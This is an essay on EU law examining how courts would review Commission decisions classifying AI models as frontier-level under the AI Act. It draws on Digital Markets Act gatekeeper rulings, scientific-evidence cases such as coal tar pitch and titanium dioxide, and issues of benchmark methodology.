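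ByteDance, which owns TikTok, lost *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024) in the General Court of the European Union. It had argued that mere doubts should be enough to trigger an investigation. The court rejected this, holding that "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard, so a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. But a company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively.

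ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case in May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) described it as the first gatekeeper dispute to reach the EU's highest court. According to Crofts's *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (2026), ByteDance argued that it only had to call its status into question, not prove it wrong.

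In October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel reports in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026) that Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also thinks the Commission must open an investigation if a company meets that standard. His opinion does not bind the Court and covers only part of ByteDance's case.

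The DMA standard fits the AI Act imperfectly. Under the DMA, a company that meets the standard gets an investigation, which it may still lose. The AI Act has no such stage, so under the guidelines a provider that meets the same standard seems to win outright. A court could find that too generous, because Article 52 asks the provider to demonstrate its case, but it could also find the word "manifestly" too strict, because the legislators did not use it. The most natural reading of Article 52 is that a provider must show, with solid evidence, that its model probably falls short of frontier capabilities.

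The choice of standard affects close cases. Suppose the margin is five points, the standard error is 2, and every gap was equally plausible beforehand. A result just over 5 points behind then makes a real shortfall more likely than not. The result would have to be 6.7 points behind for an 80% chance of a real shortfall, and 8.3 points behind for a 95% chance. The General Court did not put a percentage on "a high degree of plausibility".

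### What a provider can use as evidence

The General Court did agree with ByteDance that a company's arguments need not be expressed in figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumption. A recital of the DMA mentions how many years a company has met the thresholds as evidence of whether its position is durable. The court allowed other evidence too, because the presumption of durability is already based on those years and would be impossible to rebut if they were the only evidence allowed.

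The same reasoning limits how much the Commission can rely on compute. It may consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 operations, but if it treated that as decisive, no provider well above the threshold could rebut the presumption. It must also give real weight to benchmark results and other evidence of what the model can do.

When Meta challenged its designation as a gatekeeper, it argued that Messenger was not an important route for businesses to reach customers, partly because 73% of people used more than one messaging service. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court of the European Union found this insufficient because the survey behind that figure covered only Germany in 2021. The court also rejected a figure that Meta had calculated with a method from competition law, because Meta had not explained why the method was relevant. An AI provider that submitted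 one old benchmark in one domain would probably fail for similar reasons.

Providers also have to produce their evidence early. The judges refused to consider a document about Messenger that Meta first produced in court. According to Schrepel, Biondi would go further and require all rebuttal material to come with the notification. Article 52(2) of the AI Act also lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", so a provider that notified before training would need its scaling forecast ready by then.

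A strict deadline would work badly for AI, because the best evidence often arrives later, once the model exists. The General Court also requires the Commission to have the most complete and reliable information possible when it decides. The Commission should therefore accept new test results until it makes its decision, even if a provider cannot withhold them and first present them in court.

### The right to be heard

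The European Commission says that before it rejects a provider's arguments, it will send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. It bases these rights on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article covers any individual decision that would harm the person concerned, so it should also protect a provider facing designation.

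The more detailed procedural safeguards in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 apply only when the European Commission is considering a fine. In those cases:

- the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings;
- it can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed;
- its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but its own staff cannot.

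A provider contesting classification cannot rely on these rules directly, but it still has a right to be heard. The General Court held that the Commission had to respect this right in Meta's case, even though the DMA's article on hearings does not mention decisions of that kind either. The right covers all the facts and legal points on which a decision rests, but not the final position the Commission intends to take.

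It does not guarantee a chance to comment on every document. Meta complained about new evidence in 11 footnotes of the decision. The judges found that the Commission had already raised the underlying issues with Meta, and that much of the new material only supported findings that rested on other evidence. The Commission had also held at least six meetings with Meta and sent it at least seven requests for information before Meta notified.

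The most important evidence in a parity dispute might be a rival's test results. If the Commission disclosed only the reference model's total score, the candidate's provider could not check whether the grader had misread answers or whether one model had been given more tokens. The arrangement for fine cases would be sensible here, because outside experts could examine the rival's results task by task, along with any hidden questions, without passing them to the provider.

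The Commission may sometimes have to assess parity much faster. In urgent cases, the same regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement. If it suspects a breach of the systemic-risk duties, it would first need some basis for thinking that those duties apply.

### Taking the Commission to court

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, usually within two months and ten days. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. But automatic classification is not a Commission decision, so a provider that objects to it would normally need the Commission to reject its arguments before it could sue. Suing does not suspend the provider's duties. ByteDance asked for interim relief while its case was pending, and the General Court refused.

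Competitors may try to sue as well. The browser maker Opera went to court to have Microsoft's Edge treated as a gatekeeper service and lost in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) lists individual concern among the issues in the case. This is the requirement that a decision affect an outsider in a way that distinguishes that outsider from others. An AI company would face the same requirement if it challenged a decision that left a rival out of the systemic-risk class.

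Court cases are slow enough that the models in a dispute could be obsolete before the judges rule. ByteDance's judgment came ten months after the Commission's decision, even though the General Court had expedited the case, and Meta's took almost 33 months.

The provider could still have a reason to continue its case. The Commission removed Marketplace, Facebook's buying-and-selling service, from Meta's designation in April 2025, but only for the future. The General Court let Meta pursue its case because Meta had owed duties for Marketplace since March 2024. A platform also kept its interest in suing in an October 2026 case on designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

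No dispute over classification under the AI Act appears to have reached the EU courts. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the first case about generative AI at the Court of Justice concerns press publishers' rights against Google. The gatekeeper cases and older disputes over scientific evidence are therefore the best guide to how judges would handle parity.

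### What judges decide for themselves

EU judges interpret the law without deferring to the Commission, so they would decide for themselves whether Article 3(64) requires a match in every domain, in one domain or overall, and what counts as a single model. In July 2026 the General Court agreed with the Commission that Apple's App Store versions for different devices were one service because they had the same purpose, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). If a provider claimed that its reasoning version was a separate model, the court might reject that claim for a similar reason.

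Judges defer more to the Commission on technical assessments, such as the choice of benchmarks or weights. They ask whether the Commission made a manifest error of assessment, meaning one plain enough to justify annulling the decision, and do not replace its view with their own. Four judgments show that the Commission must still do careful work.

The 1991 judgment in Technische Universität München, Case C-269/90, concerned a comparison of technical capabilities. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if nobody in the European Community made equipment of equivalent scientific value. The Commission followed the opinion of a group of experts and found that an equivalent existed.

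The Court of Justice declared that decision invalid. Nothing showed that the experts understood the chemistry, biology and geography for which the university needed the microscope, or that they had consulted people who did. The university had not had a chance to explain its needs to them, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. The Court held that these procedural guarantees matter even more when an authority has discretion. Similarly, evaluators who know biology should take part in any finding that two models are equivalent in that field.

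In its 2002 Pfizer judgment (Case T-13/99), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU had banned it because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines, although the EU's scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The court held that the EU institutions could act before the science was settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They could also depart from expert advice if they gave specific reasons at a comparable scientific level. If the AI Act's scientific panel advised that a model was behind the frontier, the Commission could still designate it, but would have to answer the panel's reasoning.

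In Tetra Laval, Case C-12/03 P, the Commission had blocked a packaging company's takeover of a maker of bottling machines based on a forecast of what the merged company might do later. The court of first instance annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2005. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it supports the conclusion. Forecasts need particular care, so a scaling analysis that extends a curve far beyond the models tested could fail this review, whether the Commission relied on it or accepted it from a provider.

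CK Telecoms, Case C-376/20 P, concerned a merger between two British mobile networks. The General Court had required the Commission to show a "strong probability" that the merger would harm competition. In 2023 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside, held that "more likely than not" was enough, and sent the case back. If the same standard applied to designation, it would be easier to meet than a non-inferiority test. The Commission could then designate the noisy candidate from the earlier example, which had an 84% chance of being within the margin.

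Judges have more power over fines. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over them, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This power covers the penalty and does not let judges redo the comparison with the frontier. But they could reduce a fine because the provider had reasonably believed that its model did not match the frontier, or annul the decision if the finding of parity was unlawful.

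### Coal tar pitch

A regulator can apply a formula correctly and still reach an unlawful result. The best example is Bilbaína de Alquitranes, Case C-691/15 P, which concerned a coal tar residue containing many chemicals. In 2013 the Commission classified the residue as highly toxic to aquatic life, using a standard method that multiplies each toxic constituent's share of the mixture by a factor for how toxic it is, then adds the results. A mixture falls into the strictest category if the total reaches 25%. A constituent that makes up 5% of a mixture and has a factor of 10 is therefore enough on its own, because it contributes 50%.

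The 16 constituents the Commission counted made up 9.2% of the pitch. The method in effect assumed that all of this would dissolve and reach aquatic life, but the evidence showed no more than 0.0014% would. The General Court annulled the classification in 2015 because the Commission had ignored how little of the toxic material dissolved. The Commission argued on appeal that the method did not mention solubility. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2017 because the Commission still had to consider other relevant factors and could not apply the method automatically.

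A benchmark total can have the same flaw. Suppose the Commission added up exam scores to classify a model like GLM-5.2, which matches the leaders on exam questions but not on building exploits. The provider could argue that much of the model's knowledge, like the toxins in the pitch, had little practical effect because the model could not use it in long, independent work. The Commission might answer that Article 3(64) covers exam skills too, but it would have to address the objection, not just point out that the formula has no term for long tasks.

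### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint. In 2020 the Commission classified certain powder forms as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It relied on the opinion of an expert committee, which had given particular weight to a study of rats. The committee had to check whether the rats had inhaled enough powder to overload their lungs, which could have made the study unreliable. It calculated the volume of powder in the lungs from the density of individual particles. But the particles tend to clump, and the clumps are less dense, so the same mass of powder takes up more space.

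In Case T-279/20 and two related cases, the General Court annulled the classification in 2022, partly because the committee had not considered this. France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice found that the General Court had gone too far into the scientific assessment, but upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors.

The token limit in a benchmark test plays a similar role to the density in this calculation. If the Commission had used DeepSeek-R1's cut-off results to set the threshold, a provider classified on that basis would have had a strong case. Judges could not decide for themselves that 10 million tokens was the correct limit, but they could annul a decision if the Commission had not checked how many answers the test's limit cut off.

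The Commission adopted the titanium dioxide classification by delegated act, so the EU courts can review a technical finding this way even when it is part of legislation.

### Facebook Marketplace and imperfect data

In June 2026 Meta won the part of its case about Marketplace. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls this the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation. The deciding issue was whether businesses were using the service to sell to consumers.

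Meta did not officially identify business users, so the Commission counted "power sellers", users who posted at least 28 listings in a month with at least 80% of them in one category. Five weeks before the decision, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in each category, and fewer for vehicles and property, so Marketplace no longer had any business users by the Commission's measure.

The Commission designated it anyway. It called the limits "future", although they were already in force, and said that users could still be businesses "depending on the factual circumstances". The General Court found this reasoning vague and hypothetical. In court, the Commission argued that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category, but it had not said so in the decision. The judges annulled the designation because the Commission had not properly explained why the limits made no difference.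 They did not find that businesses had left Marketplace.

Benchmarks are also proxies for what a regulator wants to measure. Suppose the Commission was about to classify a model using SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI published its audit of faulty and contaminated tasks. The Commission could still find that the model matched the frontier, but it would have to explain why that finding held despite the audit.

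The Commission also wrongly thought that it had to judge the nature of Marketplace from the previous three financial years alone. The DMA sets that period for one of its size thresholds, not for deciding what kind of service a company provides. A decision's legality depends on "the facts and the law as they stood" when the Commission adopted it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

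This casts doubt on the Commission's plan to compare models with the frontier "at the time of notification". Article 3(64) does not set an earlier date. If a rival released a much stronger model between the notification and the decision, the provider could argue that the Commission had to count it. The Commission might reply that Article 52 ties the provider's arguments to the notification, but that governs when arguments are due, not which models are the most advanced. The provider seems to have the better case. Using the decision date could also hurt a provider whose model finished training in the meantime and did better than forecast.

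The EU courts are more willing to accept imperfect data from the Commission when the company could have supplied something better. The Commission used figures from a single week in 2020 to estimate Messenger's business users for three years. The judges accepted this because Meta had provided the figures and offered no alternative.

The General Court took a similar approach in 2025 in Zalando (Case T-348/23). The DSA puts stricter duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, had about 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million counted. It could not show which users had seen other sellers' listings, so the court let the Commission count all 83 million.

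By analogy, a provider that tested its model in only a few domains could hardly object if the Commission relied on those results. The Commission's position would be weaker if it used poor data when it could have run the tests itself, or if it relied on a benchmark that the provider had shown no longer worked.

### Does a scoring method need a delegated act?

One week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled the Commission decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees under the DSA (Cases T-55/24 and T-58/24). The fees depended on the number of users, and the Commission had set out its common method for counting users in those decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have adopted it by delegated act. It kept the fees in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

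These first-instance judgments would help a provider classified under a formula that the Commission had never formally adopted. The provider could cite Article 51(3) of the AI Act and the guidelines, in which the Commission says that the tools and methods for evaluating high-impact capabilities "are to be further specified" by delegated act.

But the AI Act does not require a delegated act for every use of a benchmark. Article 51(1)(a) and Annex XIII already refer to benchmarks. If the Commission could not use any benchmark until it had adopted a delegated act, nobody could apply the basic test in the meantime. The Zalando judgment supports this view, because the General Court upheld Zalando's designation even though the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on how to count users.

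The 2025 cases seem to differ because the Commission relied on Zalando's own figures, whereas it set the fees using a common method of its own. For AI, the Commission can probably use benchmark results, and even a weighted average, as evidence in an individual assessment where the provider can argue for a different method. But if it published a formula with fixed weights and a fixed threshold, and classified every model that reached the threshold, it would be adding a general rule to the Act, which should require a delegated act.

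The Commission cannot avoid the problem by calling a fixed formula "guidance", because a court would probably treat the formula as a rule if the Commission rejected every argument against it. The coal tar case suggests that even if the Commission set the formula in a delegated act, it would have to consider evidence that the formula gave a misleading result for a particular model.

### What a decision would have to record

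The Commission cannot repair a poorly reasoned decision with new explanations in court. To survive review, a decision that a model matches the frontier should record:

- how the Commission reads Article 3(64), and which models it considered the most advanced on the date of the decision;
- who had the burden of proof, what standard applied, and how any uncertainty in the results affected the finding;
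- the versions, settings and token limits used for both models, and the share of answers that were cut off;
- why the benchmarks and weights suit this model, and what they leave out;
- the margin, the reason for it, and the measurement error in the gap;
- the provider's main objections and any expert advice that the Commission did not follow, with a specific answer to each;
- what the provider or its outside experts could see of the reference model's results;
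- whether the finding changes when the Commission removes any one benchmark or makes a reasonable change to the weights or settings.

The last item could prevent a decision from being annulled over a mistake. In the Meta case, the General Court repeated that an error in the reasoning does not justify annulment if it could not have changed the outcome. In the Joint Research Centre example, removing HumanEval would have brought Mistral Large into the class, so an error in that one test could have changed the outcome. If a model stayed above the line whichever test the Commission removed, its provider would have much less to challenge.
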